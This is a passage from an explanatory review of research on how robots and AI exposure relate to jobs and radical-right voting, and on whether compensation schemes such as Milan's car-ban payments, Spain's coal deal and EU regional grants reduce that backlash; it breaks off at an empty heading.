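Frey and colleagues compared the 2012 and 2016 presidential elections in 3,108 American counties. They estimated local exposure to robots with a shift-share measure based on the national increase in robots per thousand workers in each industry. The Republican share of the two-party vote rose by 2 percentage points more for each additional robot per thousand workers. The estimate fell to 0.5 points when they compared only counties in the same state and controlled for education, race, manufacturing and Chinese imports. It rose to 1.3 points when they used the area's industries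 in 1980 as an instrument.

These effects are modest. A county with fairly high exposure had about 0.66 more new robots per thousand workers than one with fairly low exposure. That implies a difference of 0.4 to 0.9 points in the Republican share, which rose by 5.9 points in the average county.

Frey and colleagues then calculated that if exposure to robots had grown 95 percent less after 2011, Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania, and therefore the presidency. But her margin in Pennsylvania would have been only 0.01 percent of the vote. With the estimate of 0.5 points instead of 1.3, she would have gained only Michigan, and Donald Trump would still have won. It is much safer to conclude that robots affected some votes than that they changed the outcome.

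County results cannot show whether the workers at risk changed their own votes. Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021), in *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, therefore studied individuals in 13 Western European countries between 1999 and 2015. They could not simply use people's current jobs. A welder who lost his job to a robot and now drives a taxi would appear to be safe from robots. Instead they estimated which jobs each person would probably have held before robots spread. In simplified form, a person's exposure is

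$$E_i = R_{ct} \sum_o p_{io}\, a_o$$

Here $p_{io}$ is the probability that someone with person $i$'s skills, background and region would have worked in occupation $o$, $a_o$ is how easily machines can do that occupation's work, and $R_{ct}$ is the pace of robot adoption in country $c$ at time $t$. Suppose a man would have been equally likely to work on an assembly line ($a_o = 0.8$) or as a caretaker ($a_o = 0.2$). The sum is then 0.5, and his exposure is twice as high in a country that adopts robots twice as fast.

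People with fairly high exposure to automation were 3.5 percentage points more likely to vote for the radical right than people with fairly low exposure, according to the researchers' university, Bocconi. That is a large difference, since average support for these parties was about 5 percent. In northern France in 2002, the gap between the most and least exposed people reached 6.5 points.

The measure identifies kinds of people, not individuals known to have lost work to a robot. Less educated men in industrial regions may have moved toward the radical right in the same years for other reasons. An earlier version, *We Were The Robots* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2019), dealt with part of this problem by using robot adoption in other countries as an instrument. It also found that more exposed people viewed their economic conditions more negatively, were less satisfied with democracy and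 were less confident that they could influence politics.

In their 2021 study, Anelli and colleagues still found a link between robots and radical right votes after controlling for whether people felt a threat to their status. If robots changed votes only by making people feel less respected, the link should have largely disappeared. But surveys measure feelings about status imprecisely, and controlling for status removes any effect that robots had through it. The result suggests that loss of status is not the only way robots affected votes, but it does not show how much status mattered.

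It is also unclear why these workers turned right rather than left. Stanig told PsyPost that he and his colleagues suspected the decline of labor unions was part of the reason but had not yet tested the idea.

### Falling behind while keeping a job

In *The Declining Middle* (2020), the political scientist Thomas Kurer argued that lost income alone does not explain how workers react politically. He studied people in routine jobs, such as bookkeeping or assembly, which follow set procedures. Those who dropped out of such work tended to abstain from voting, while those who kept their jobs but fell relative to others turned to the radical right. A payroll clerk, for example, may earn as much as ever but notice that her firm now values its data analysts more.

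The Institute for the Future of Work describes a similar pattern in related research. Radical right parties won over people who were just about managing and feared a future decline, while people already in hardship became more apathetic. When other parties' supporters abstain, a radical party's share of the vote can also rise without it gaining any voters. If a party has 10 of 100 votes and 10 of the other voters stay at home, its share rises from 10 to 11.1 percent.

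This only partly resembles Weimar. The shopkeepers and farmers who turned to the Nazis still had work but had lost a great deal of income, so their votes cannot be attributed to status loss alone. Many of the unemployed voted Communist instead of abstaining.

Status can also fall between generations. Jacobs and Kayser's *Downward Mobility and Far-Right Party Support* (2025) compared people's occupations with their parents' in 11 Western European countries between 2002 and 2020. People in lower-status jobs than their parents were more likely to vote for the far right, while those in higher-status jobs were hardly less likely to.

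The difficulty is to separate the effect of falling from the effects of where a person started and ended. Jacobs and Kayser used a method called the diagonal reference model, which in simplified form is

$$V = w\,m_o + (1-w)\,m_d + \beta D$$

where $V$ is the expected far-right vote, $m_o$ is the vote among people who were born into the person's original class and stayed there, and $m_d$ is the same for the class in which the person ended up. The weight $w$ shows how much origins matter, and $D$ is 1 for someone who has moved down. As an invented example, suppose 4 percent of professionals with professional parents vote for the far right, as do 12 percent of manual workers with manual parents. If both classes matter equally, a professional's son in manual work would have an 8 percent chance of doing so. If 11 percent of such sons actually vote for the far right, the fall itself accounts for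 3 points.

Jacobs and Kayser describe several reasons why a fall might have this effect. People may want a party to restore their old standing, become nostalgic, grow more hostile to outsiders, or feel disappointed in a system that promised them more. Downward mobility was strongly associated with anti-establishment views and with worries about the economic effects of immigration, but only weakly with xenophobia. This pattern best fits the explanation based on disappointment.

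Better jobs usually bring more money and more respect, so the study cannot fully separate the two. But it includes people whom studies of layoffs miss, such as graduates who never find a job in their field and end up in lower-status work than their parents.

Across 15 European countries, people who thought technology threatened their own job were more likely to vote for left-wing parties and less likely to vote for the populist right. People who worried about its effect on jobs in general were more likely to vote for the populist right. One interpretation is that people who expect to lose their own pay want the state to protect them, while those who worry about jobs in general fear that workers like them will lose standing in society.

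This seems to contradict Anelli and colleagues, who found that vulnerable people vote for the radical right. Both results can be true if many vulnerable people do not know what threatens them, as the 2016 American election survey suggested. A worker who correctly sees a machine as the threat may have less reason to support a party that blames foreigners.

Some people also gain from new technology, and most of them are not rich. *Neither Left Behind nor Superstar*, by Gallego, Kurer and Schöll, found that many skilled British workers gained modestly from digital technology and tended to support the political status quo. AI may put some of these workers at risk, which could weaken that support.

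### What workers value, and what they expect from AI

The newest evidence on standing and AI comes from *What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026), which surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India in June and July 2026. Julian Jacobs, who is not the Jacobs of the mobility study, works at Google DeepMind, an AI developer that supported the survey. The polling organization More in Common carried it out. The Indian respondents were far from typical of their country, since 77 percent had a university degree.

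Jacobs asked workers how important different aspects of a job were to them and sorted 6,224 people into four profiles by what they rated highest. He also asked whether they would quit in exchange for a guaranteed income, starting at 60 percent of their current pay and rising in steps to 120 percent. The last column of the table shows how much pessimism about AI's effect on national politics rises with each additional standard deviation of expected harm to jobs in the respondent's industry.

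| Profile | Valued most | Share of workers | Would not quit for 120% of pay | Would seek paid work or start a business on a basic income | Added political pessimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | Pay and benefits | 26% | 14% | 39% | 0.41 SD |
| Intrinsic | Purpose, learning, contributing to society | 33% | 23% | 46% | 0.54 SD |
| Community | Belonging and company | 23% | 17% | 46% | 0.51 SD |
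| Status-driven | Recognition | 17% | 17% | 55% | 0.48 SD |

By this count, almost three quarters of workers care most about something other than pay. The figure depends partly on how Jacobs broke ties. About a third of the classified workers gave two or three categories the same top score, and he put each of them in the tied category where such a score was rarest, which was usually not pay. The profiles were about equally common among rich and poor workers, and among white-collar and manual workers.

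A fifth of all workers would not quit even for 120 percent of their pay. Jacobs explains such answers with an equation for the smallest income that would persuade someone to leave:

$$T^* = M + \frac{N_W - N_{NW}}{\alpha}$$

Here $M$ is current pay, $N_W$ is the non-monetary value of working, $N_{NW}$ is the non-monetary value of life without the job, and $\alpha$ converts money into satisfaction. If a nurse earns £30,000 and the purpose and companionship she would lose by leaving are worth another £6,000 to her, she needs £36,000, or 120 percent of her pay, to make up for losing the job.

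The same equation also complicates the idea that work is a source of meaning. Slightly more than half of workers would quit for 80 percent of their pay or less, so for them $N_W$ must be smaller than $N_{NW}$, which means that, apart from the money, they would rather not do their present job.

Status-driven workers would leave their jobs for the least money. Among those who accepted an offer, the median was 60 percent of pay, compared with 80 percent for intrinsic workers. They might still take a layoff badly. Many planned to use the income to look for other work or start a business, and a person who chooses to leave has not had to learn that software can do her job. The survey therefore measures attachment to a job better than it measures the loss of standing when a machine takes it.

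Forty percent of white-collar workers thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would replace their job within ten years, compared with 29 percent of manual and service workers. Yet people who thought their own job more at risk were less pessimistic about AI's effect on politics. Many of them, especially those driven by status, expected AI to be good for jobs in their industry.

By contrast, workers who expected harm to their industry were more politically pessimistic in every profile, and the difference was about 0.1 standard deviations larger among those who valued something other than pay. Jacobs sees this as possible evidence that people react more strongly when they stand to lose more than money.

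The evidence for that is thin. Respondents rated AI's effects on their industry and on politics on the same scale, so anyone who dislikes AI would tend to rate both badly. In Britain, Jacobs also asked whether the political and economic system is rigged in favor of the rich and powerful. People who expected AI to harm their industry agreed more often, but workers who valued pay most did not differ reliably from the rest. All these results are correlations from a single survey, and Jacobs stresses that they cannot show whether fear of AI makes people pessimistic or the reverse.

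People who expected more harm from AI were not significantly more likely to say they would vote for a right-wing or populist party in any of the four profiles. Intrinsic and status-driven workers who expected more harm to their industry were less likely to say so. In Britain, intrinsic and transactional workers who expected harm to their industry supported redistribution more.

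## What AI has done to jobs and votes so far

By late 2026 the clearest sign of AI in American employment figures was a shortage of new white-collar jobs. Americans held about 31.9 million such jobs, but would have held 33.4 million if employment had followed its 2005 to 2019 trend. The Burning Glass Institute, which studies labor markets, and the nonprofit RAISE US estimated this gap of 1.5 million, or 4.5 percent, in a November 2026 report. The report's researchers think the gap comes from workers whom employers never hired rather than from layoffs, according to *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026).

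### Jobs that nobody was hired for

AI may explain only part of the gap. The researchers also mention higher interest rates and the end of the hiring boom that followed the pandemic. The size of the gap also depends on the trend used to measure it. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The other 800,000 missing jobs are growth that the trend predicted but that didn't happen, and hiring might have slowed even without AI.

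Job ads are a better hint that AI is involved. In industries that use AI widely, the share of ads for entry-level jobs was 3 to 8 percent below its recent average in the year to June 2026, while the share across the whole economy hardly changed. Higher interest rates alone would not obviously reduce the entry-level share in just these industries, but another possible explanation is that the industries that use AI most hired too many people during the pandemic. Older figures are harder to interpret. Entry-level ads in New York fell by about 37 percent between 2022 and 2024, according to the Burning Glass Institute's *For Young New York Job Hunters, Entry-Level Roles Are Vanishing* (2026), but ChatGPT came out only at the end of 2022.

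RAISE US has more than $500 million to spend on education and training, and its partners include Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation, according to *AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026). Its chief executive, the former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo, told Boak that unemployment "could destabilize our country and our democracy". RAISE US therefore has reason to look for job losses, which makes the report's caution about their cause reassuring.

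The loss is easier to see among new graduates. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, found that initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and initial earnings by 13 percent among graduates in the subjects most exposed to AI. Earnings fell partly because graduates took jobs in lower-paying sectors. Some of them have probably lost social status as well as income.

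Edlich and Slok (2026), of the investment firm Apollo, found a different pattern in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*. They compared 321 occupations between 2015 and 2025 by how much people used Anthropic's AI model, Claude, for each occupation's work. They found no effect on employment, but report that real wage growth in the most exposed occupations declined by 6.7 percent after 2023. They estimate the total loss at $28 billion a year for 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each. A 3 percent raise shrinking to 2.8 percent would not cause a loss that large, so they presumably mean that pay ended up about 6.7 percent lower than it would have been. Low-paid service workers lost the most and top earners lost nothing measurable, which does not fit well with the idea that AI mainly hurts graduates and office workers.

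The two American estimates of employment have opposite weaknesses. Edlich and Slok compared occupations with one another, so their result misses any hiring slowdown that affected all of them equally, just as a comparison between Weimar towns misses a national shock. The Burning Glass trend includes every change in white-collar work since 2019, whether or not AI caused it. An occupation can also hire fewer beginners and still employ as many people as before, if its older workers stay longer.

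These losses are small and slow compared with those in Weimar Germany, which lost more than a quarter of its jobs between 1929 and 1932. None of these studies links AI to lost savings, unpayable debts or spending cuts, and debts and spending cuts seem to have helped the Nazis more than lost income did.

### AI hiring and the 2024 American election

Robots have tended to help the right, but AI hiring may have helped the Democrats in 2024. Antoniades, Balcazar and colleagues (2025), in *The Electoral Consequences of AI Adoption*, compared the presidential votes of 2,715 counties in 2020 and 2024. Their measure of AI adoption is, in simplified form,

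$$A_c = \sum_j s_{cj}\,\left(a_{cj}^{2024} - a_{cj}^{2020}\right)$$

where $s_{cj}$ is the share of county $c$'s workers who were in occupation $j$ in about 2009, and $a_{cj}$ is the share of that occupation's job ads in the county that ask for AI skills. If a fifth of a county's workers are in marketing and the AI share of marketing ads rises from 1 to 2 percent, marketing adds 0.2 percentage points to the county's score.

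A score one standard deviation higher, or roughly one more AI ad in every thousand, raised the Democratic vote share by an estimated 3.4 points. The effect was about 5 points in counties where Republicans had previously won more than 70 percent of the vote, and about 2 points in Democratic strongholds.

Antoniades and colleagues offer a different explanation for each kind of county. They think moderate voters in Republican areas rewarded President Joe Biden's party for a good local job market. Survey data support this, since moderates in places with more AI hiring reported less unemployment and rated the economy more highly. In Democratic strongholds, AI jobs seem to have attracted more graduates, who tend to vote Democratic.

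The size of the effect is doubtful. The Democrats' national share fell by about 3 points between the two elections, so one extra ad per thousand would have had a larger effect than everything else that moved the national vote. A party that gains 3.4 points should increase its lead over its rival by nearly twice that, but the paper reports that the margin of victory grew by only 0.5 points.

It is also hard to tell whether AI hiring changed how people voted. The measure uses changes in each county's own job ads, whereas a standard shift-share measure uses national changes. A county that was prospering for some other reason might therefore both advertise more AI jobs and vote for the party in office. Antoniades and colleagues controlled for robots, Chinese imports and Covid-19, among other things, and found no similar effect between 2016 and 2020. But a local boom that began after 2020 could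 still explain the result.

Even if the effect is real, it may not favor the left for long. If voters were rewarding the party in power, new AI jobs should now help Republicans, who have held the presidency since January 2025. But if the arrival of graduates mattered more, those jobs should still help Democrats.

Democratic areas may also have the most to lose from AI. *The political geography of AI exposure* (Muro, Jones and Methkupally, 2026) ranks counties by how much of their work people already do with Claude. Tasks that Claude completes mostly by itself count twice as much as tasks it helps with. Sixty-two of the 100 most exposed counties voted Democratic in 2024. Muro and colleagues stress that this reflects where office workers live and does not mean that AI changed anyone's vote.

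Occupation also explains most of the difference in AI use at work between the parties' supporters. In early 2026, 30.1 percent of Democrats and 25 percent of Republicans used AI frequently at work, but *The Politics of AI* (Bloom and Makridis, 2026) found no significant gap after controlling for education. Democrats and Republicans saw about the same risk of losing their jobs to AI until the end of 2025, but a gap of 4.2 points had opened by early 2026.

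### Exposed workers in Europe

Studies of European workers disagree on how exposure to AI relates to support for the radical right. In *The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence*, Lall (2026) found that Western Europeans in occupations more exposed to AI were more likely to support the mainstream right and less likely to support redistribution, the left or the populist right. He argues that these workers expect AI to make them more productive and better paid without putting their jobs at much greater risk, so they see less need for protection. He supports this with experiments as well as survey correlations.

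*How does AI occupational exposure impact workers' political behaviour?* examined 26 European countries and found that workers in occupations more exposed to AI were more likely to support the radical right. Lower trust in politics and a tendency to blame migration seemed to explain the link, as in the American research on automation. But the data come from three rounds of the European Social Survey conducted between 2016 and 2022, before ChatGPT existed, so few respondents can have been reacting to AI as people know it now. The study is therefore better evidence about the kind of worker AI may threaten than about the effects of AI itself.

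*From Aspiration to Disillusion?* (Inglese, 2025), a British study, examines a group closer to the graduates who are not being hired. It uses repeated surveys of the same people between 2017 and 2024, and focuses on those who had been students before ChatGPT's release. Inglese predicted which occupations people from each of 18 fields of study would enter, then combined those occupations' exposure to AI with changes in their vacancies to measure the threat to each field. This let him test whether opinions changed more after December 2022 among students in threatened fields than among other students.

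Inglese found that political views and party support in the UK changed very little with exposure to AI. On a five-point scale, support for redistribution rose by just over 0.02 points for each additional standard deviation of exposure on two of his three measures, and hardly at all on the third. Support for Reform UK, a radical right party, did not increase, and the estimates make a rise of more than about half a percentage point unlikely. On one measure, the Labour vote rose by 1 percentage point. Inglese suggests this may have been a vote against the government, since Labour was in opposition until July 2024.

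### Why the results conflict

Much of the disagreement comes from the word "exposure", which has a different meaning in each study.

| Study | What a high score means | Who gained support |
|---|---|---|
| Antoniades and colleagues | Local employers want more people with AI skills | Democrats, then in office |
| Lall | A person's occupation is highly exposed to AI | Mainstream right |
| *How does AI occupational exposure impact workers’ political behaviour?* | AI patents overlap with the tasks of a person's occupation | Radical right |
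| Inglese | A person's field of study leads to exposed jobs with weaker demand | No party clearly |

There is little reason to expect a county where employers are adding jobs and advertising for AI engineers to vote like students whose fields lead to fewer vacancies. Scores for occupations also mix winners and losers. In one widely used index, which Inglese uses too, education managers, psychologists and lawyers are among the most exposed, and house builders and gardeners are among the least. The index counts how many of an occupation's tasks AI can perform, but doesn't measure whether AI will replace or help the people in it. Scores rise with education and pay, which influence votes regardless of AI. Even experts' lists of vulnerable jobs differ widely, according to *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026).

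*The Political Effects of the AI Revolution* separates exposure to AI from complementarity, which is how far AI helps people with their work instead of replacing them. Europeans whose jobs combined high exposure with high complementarity were less likely to support right-wing populists or redistribution. Those whose jobs had high complementarity but low exposure were more likely to support both. Over the past two decades, the first pattern has weakened and the second has grown stronger.

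A study's result could depend on how many of the exposed workers in its sample are helped by AI and how many are replaced. Suppose, as an invented example, that exposure makes workers whom AI helps 3 percentage points less likely to vote for the radical right, and workers whom it replaces 2 points more likely. If AI helps 70 percent of the exposed workers, the average effect is a fall of 1.5 points. If it helps only 30 percent, the average effect is a rise of 0.5 points. Two studies could therefore get opposite results even if each type of worker reacted the same way in both.

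Expectations also matter, and the workers in Lall's study may have been unusually optimistic. *Linking artificial intelligence job exposure to expectations* (Green, Grant and colleagues, 2025) reports that 24 percent of the British workers surveyed expected to lose from AI and only 10 percent expected to gain. Experts' scores of how exposed jobs are to AI only partly explained these answers. Workers who expected to gain and those who expected to lose supported redistribution about equally, but they disagreed about immigration and spending on education and training.

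Fear of AI may also lead people to withdraw from politics instead of choosing a radical party. AlphaGalileo's *Perceiving AI as a ‘job killer’ negatively influences attitudes toward democracy* reports that in 38 European countries, people who thought AI destroyed more jobs than it created were less satisfied with democracy and less engaged in politics. The researchers, Granulo, Raff and Fuchs, then ran experiments in Britain and the United States. People who read that AI would replace human labor expressed less trust in democratic institutions, and less willingness to take part in political decisions about AI, than people who read that it would create jobs. Similarly, in the 2026 survey of work values, workers who expected harm from AI were more pessimistic about politics but no more likely to favor populist parties.

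No study in the table compares people who lost work to AI with similar people who kept theirs. Inglese's study comes closest, but his data end in 2024. So do the data of Antoniades and colleagues, who warn that they observed only the early stage of adoption. There is no good evidence yet that job losses from AI have moved voters to radical parties, and little evidence that they would not, because until recently there were few such losses to study.

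### What politicians propose

Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, studied what parties were offering voters who worry about AI. They collected 1.5 million speeches from 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026, then used a language model to pick out 5,317 speeches about AI and work and to classify what each speaker feared, hoped for and proposed. The model's labels for whether a speech was about AI and work matched a human reader's in 97.8 percent of the 538 speeches they checked.

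Speeches on AI and work are still rare, but their share of all speeches rose from about 0.2 percent in 2023 to about 0.6 percent in early 2026. Of the responses speakers proposed, 55.2 percent were to promote or invest in AI, 21.8 percent to regulate or restrict it, and 20.6 percent to train people.

Radical-right politicians talk about AI much as conservatives and liberals do, as an opportunity for growth and national strength, and mostly want to speed up its adoption. They have not taken up the cause of workers threatened by it. The radical left is AI's main opponent. About nine in ten of its speeches that took a clear view described AI as a threat to work, and it usually called for regulation. Greens were divided between regulating AI and promoting it, while social democrats saw threat and opportunity about equally but leaned toward adoption. Parties in government were more favorable to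 AI than parties in opposition.

In 1932, by contrast, the Nazis had a promise ready for indebted farmers. A clerk who loses her job to software today will seldom hear a radical right politician blame the software, though she may hear one blame immigrants. This could change quickly. Chueri and Törnberg think visible job losses might give the radical right a new opening. Parliamentary speeches are also an imperfect guide to what parties tell voters in campaigns.

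However, making AI a party issue might not win many votes. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) ran a survey experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy and concluded that politicizing AI reduces its potential to mobilize people. That would help explain why so few parties have tried.

Politicians rarely propose compensating people who lose work. Compensation made up only 2.3 percent of the responses they proposed, even though Chueri and Törnberg counted everything from unemployment insurance to basic income. Nearly two thirds of the compensation proposals were for income support, and the rest were for shorter working hours. Almost all came from the left, and even the radical left proposed regulation far more often.

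## Does compensation reduce the backlash?

Politicians rarely propose compensating people who lose work to AI, but economists have long recommended it for people hurt by other disruptive changes. If new technology or trade creates more wealth than it destroys, the winners could pay the losers and still come out ahead. Foster and Frieden's *Compensation, Austerity, and Populism* describes research from the 1970s and 1980s on the politics of this idea. Countries that traded more tended to have larger governments, and small European states that could not avoid foreign competition built broad welfare systems to protect people from it.

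The argument that compensation prevents radicalization has three premises. Economic losses must be a cause of the radical vote, the help must make up for what people lost, and the people who lost must receive the help and notice it. Many politicians also assume that voters will give them credit. A simple formula shows how much depends on the premises holding together:

$$R = L\,(1 - c\,s)$$

Here $L$ is the number of people per 100 affected who would turn to a radical party without help, $c$ is the share of them whom the help reaches, $s$ is the share of their loss that it replaces, and $R$ is the number who still turn. Suppose 10 of every 100 people affected would turn to a radical party without help. If help reaches 60 percent of those 10 and replaces half of their loss, 7 will still turn. The formula assumes that replacing half a loss halves its political effect, which may overstate how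 much help does if people also resent how they lost the money.

### A car ban in Milan

In July 2018 Milan's mayor, Giuseppe Sala of the center-left Democratic Party, announced a weekday ban on the most polluting cars in an area where 97 percent of the city's residents live. The Lega, a radical right party, led opposition to the ban. For *The Political Consequences of Green Policies* (2023), Colantone, Di Lonardo and colleagues surveyed 1,073 car owners about their cars and their votes. Owners of banned cars reported a median loss of €3,750, about 17 percent of the median resident's yearly income before tax.

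People with old diesel cars might have favored the Lega even without the ban, so Colantone and colleagues compared them with owners of cars it didn't cover. The ban applied to diesel cars that met the Euro 4 emission standard, but not to petrol cars of the same standard or to any car that met the newer Euro 5 standard. The table gives invented Lega vote shares for owners of diesel and petrol cars under each standard.

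| Emission standard | Petrol owners | Diesel owners |
|---|---|---|
| Euro 4 | 22% | 37% (banned) |
| Euro 5 | 20% | 22% |

Among owners of Euro 5 cars, which the ban did not affect, diesel owners are 2 points more likely to vote for the Lega. Among owners of Euro 4 cars the gap is 15 points. The ban's effect is the difference between the two gaps:

$$(37 - 22) - (22 - 20) = 13$$

The real estimate was 13.5 points in the European Parliament election of May 2019, when 24.4 percent of the sample voted for the Lega. Owners of the banned cars had not been moving toward the party before the announcement. They had not turned against environmental policy, and were more interested than other owners in donating to a local anti-smog group. But they were 36 points more likely to say that protecting the environment was more the job of governments and big companies than of citizens. This is good evidence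 for the first premise, although the drivers may have resented being singled out as well as losing money.

The city offered affected residents money toward another vehicle or a public transport pass. Those who received it were no more likely to switch to the Lega than owners of permitted cars, which suggests that compensation canceled the whole effect.

The dates make this much less certain. The scheme opened in April 2019, a month before the election, and at first accepted only people on low incomes. Colantone and colleagues counted drivers as compensated if they had received money by January 2021, so many of them probably had nothing yet when they voted, though they may have expected it. Drivers also had to apply, and those who already distrusted the mayor may have been less willing to, so the compensated drivers might have stayed away from the Lega even without a scheme. Colantone and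 colleagues acknowledge both problems and do not claim that the payments caused the difference.

The drivers' own ban began only in October 2019, so they were voting on a loss that the city had announced but not yet fully imposed, much like the Swedish workers who had received layoff notices.

### A negotiated end to coal mining in Spain

Spain's government offered coal miners compensation before their jobs disappeared. In October 2018, after six weeks of talks with unions and mining companies, the Socialist government agreed to close 28 mines by the end of 2019 and to provide €250 million in support and investment by 2027. Miners over 48, or with 25 years of service, could retire early. Younger miners would get €10,000, retraining, and 35 days' pay for every year of service, which comes to almost a year's pay for a miner with ten years of service. The mining towns would also get money for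 new businesses and for restoring the landscape.

Governing parties usually lose votes where jobs disappear. In the April 2019 election, however, the Socialists' vote share rose about 1.8 percentage points more in 108 municipalities in or near the mining areas than in 416 others in the same three provinces. The party's vote share had changed similarly in both groups over the four previous elections. The gain was smaller farther from the nearest mine.

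Payments to miners do not seem to explain the result, because the Socialists did not gain more where miners made up a larger share of the population. The party did gain more in Asturias, where 31 percent of mining workers belonged to a union, than in León and Teruel, where about 20 percent did. Unions had held local meetings to explain the deal and had publicly supported the Socialists. Their support could have persuaded people who would never receive a payment, but three provinces are too few to separate the unions' influence from other differences between Asturias and the other two.

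The Spanish result is also limited to votes for the party that made the deal. It does not show whether the radical right did worse, which matters most for the argument about radicalization. No comparable mining towns lost their mines without an agreement, so it is impossible to say how many votes the party would have lost if the mines had closed without one. Coal was a declining industry that depended on subsidies, and European Union (EU) rules required uncompetitive mines to close. Miners had little hope of keeping their jobs, which made a decent settlement more attractive.

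The €250 million comes to almost €150,000 for each of the about 1,700 miners and subcontractors who expected to lose their work, though much of the money was for their towns. A government could not easily spend as much per job if AI replaced hundreds of thousands of people.

### Money for poor regions

The EU spends far more on declining places. Between 2007 and 2013, regions whose output per person was below 75 percent of the EU average qualified for much larger grants. *Populist Voting and Losers' Discontent* (Albanese, Barone and de Blasio, 2022) compared Italian municipalities within 50 kilometers of the border between qualifying and non-qualifying regions. The two sides had similar exposure to immigration, Chinese imports, robots and austerity, but municipalities on the southern side, which qualified, received about €125 more per person a year.

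Albanese and colleagues measured populism in the 2013 election with a score. They multiplied each party's vote share by a rating of its hostility to the political establishment, from 0 to 100, and added up the results. If a party rated 90 won 40 percent and a party rated 30 won the rest, the score would be

$$0.4 \times 90 + 0.6 \times 30 = 54$$

The extra money lowered the score by 5 points, or about 9 percent. In the invented example, about 8 percent of voters would have to switch from the first party to the second to produce the same drop.

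The score mostly reflects support for the Five Star Movement, a new party, rather than the radical right. Albanese and colleagues found no effect on a separate score for authoritarian views. They also tried a simpler measure that classed each party as populist or not, but it counted the mainstream Democratic Party as populist, so it adds little support for their finding.

Albanese and colleagues found no gain in employment, businesses or population, so the money did not work by reviving the economy. Its effect was similar whether it paid for public works, subsidies or the running costs of local government. Voters did not become more pro-European either. They seem to have reacted to short-term relief without giving the EU credit for it, so compensation may work even when recipients are not grateful.

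Compensation may not win people back to moderate parties either. The grants reduced votes for populist parties but did not increase votes for others. In a VoxEU column on an earlier version of the study, Albanese and colleagues report that the grants also reduced turnout by 9 percentage points, so many people who would otherwise have voted for a populist party probably stayed at home. That might satisfy a government that only wants to keep such parties out of power, but it is weak evidence that people trust democracy more.

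The most direct evidence that regional spending can weaken the radical right comes from *Paying Off Populism* (Gold and Lehr, 2025), which studied the same kind of grant across Europe in European Parliament elections between 1999 and 2019. One of its three methods compared regions just above and just below the limit for funding. The paper estimates that the grants reduced the vote share of right-fringe parties by about 2.5 percentage points. A 2024 policy brief by Gold and Lehr puts the reduction at 15 to 20 percent of those parties' vote and also reports greater trust in democratic institutions.

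Other comparisons found no effect. Albanese and colleagues cite a study of the border between West Wales, which received large EU grants, and East Wales, which did not. The study found that the grants made no difference to the vote for Brexit. A referendum on leaving the EU differs from a general election, but West Wales had unusually good reason to vote Remain because the EU funded its grants.

*A False Promise for the Left Behind* (Lang and Lattmann, 2026) offers a reason for the conflicting results. It combines surveys of 1.4 million Europeans from 1990 to 2024 and finds that regional grants reduced hostility to the EU only among people with senior jobs, high incomes or a good education. Companies have to apply for most of this money and pay part of each project's cost. Large, productive companies are best at that, and within them managers handle the application and get the bigger budget,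 while a machine operator whose job depends on the grant may never hear of it.

Better publicity might not be enough. Lang and Lattmann also gave information about the grants to some of the 2,046 people in a German survey, and again only the better-off groups became less discontented. People with low incomes and few qualifications saw no benefit to themselves. In the formula, $c$ is small among the people governments most want to reach.

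The Italian results show that hostility to the EU can stay the same while support for radical parties falls, so Lang and Lattmann do not refute the findings on votes. But they give good reason to doubt that money for a region automatically helps the people in it who lost most.

### Unemployment benefits and the workers they miss

Benefits paid to individuals avoid that problem. In *Compensation, austerity and populism* (2026), Foster and Frieden examined 134 national elections in 16 Western European countries between 1990 and 2021, and surveys of individual voters. Populist parties did worse where governments spent more on unemployment benefits and on helping people back to work, after allowing for unemployment, immigration and industrial decline. The link was particularly strong among the long-term unemployed and current and former union members, according to King's College London's *Could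 better welfare support curb rise of populism?* (2026).

The size of the effect is hard to believe. In an earlier draft covering 17 countries, Foster and Frieden estimated that a 25 percent increase in this spending from its average would be associated with a drop in the average voter's chance of supporting a populist party from 13 to 7 percent. If this relationship were causal, a modest increase in benefits would almost halve the populist vote.

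Countries with generous benefits also differ from others in their unions, electoral systems, histories and much else. Sixteen countries provide few independent comparisons, however many elections each has held. The draft's measure of generosity adds spending on early retirement to spending on unemployment benefits and divides the total by the unemployment rate, so it can fall when unemployment rises even if no benefits are cut. Suppose a country spends 1 percent of its output on each when unemployment is 8 percent. If unemployment rises to 12 percent and nobody's benefit changes, unemployment benefits will cost 1.5 percent of output and early retirement still 1 percent. The country's score falls from 0.25 to 0.21, which looks like a cut of about a sixth. Controlling for unemployment reduces this problem but may not remove it. Foster and Frieden say that their data do not allow strong causal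 claims.

They also found that benefit cuts were associated with more votes for populists, especially on the left. This agrees with the British evidence on austerity but, as Albanese and colleagues point out, does not prove that adding a benefit has the opposite effect. People who feel losses more strongly than gains may punish a €100 monthly cut much more than they reward a €100 increase.

The main evidence that compensation does not reduce the backlash concerns automation. According to Foster and Frieden, the political scientist Jane Gingrich found in 2019 that compensating workers who faced automation had "weak or inconsistent" effects on their votes across countries and might even strengthen the far right. Jacobs asks why, if automation costs these workers money, giving them money does not keep them from the populist right.

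Compensation may do little to reduce the backlash because most of the workers behind it never receive any. The routine workers who turned to the radical right in Kurer's research still had jobs, so they could not claim unemployment benefits, however generous. Such benefits may reduce the backlash only among people who qualify for them, who are a smaller group than those who don't. This would also explain why Foster and Frieden found the strongest link among the long-term unemployed, while Gingrich found little effect among workers at risk from machines.

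Alternatively, the clerk may have lost standing, which a payment does not restore. Governments could extend support to people in work if the problem is eligibility, but more generous payments would achieve little if the problem is lost standing. Similarly, some workers in Jacobs's survey would not give up their jobs for any sum he offered.

Some forms of help may even increase support for the radical right. *Labour market policies and support for populist radical right parties* examined surveys from 14 European countries between 2014 and 2018. Where governments protected jobs more strongly, or spent more on training and job placement, highly specialized workers and those in simple routine jobs seemed more inclined to vote for the radical right. Workers may take an offer of training to mean that their present skills are worthless. But governments may also spend more on training where such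 workers are already in trouble, which is hard to rule out by comparing countries.

### Which help fits which loss

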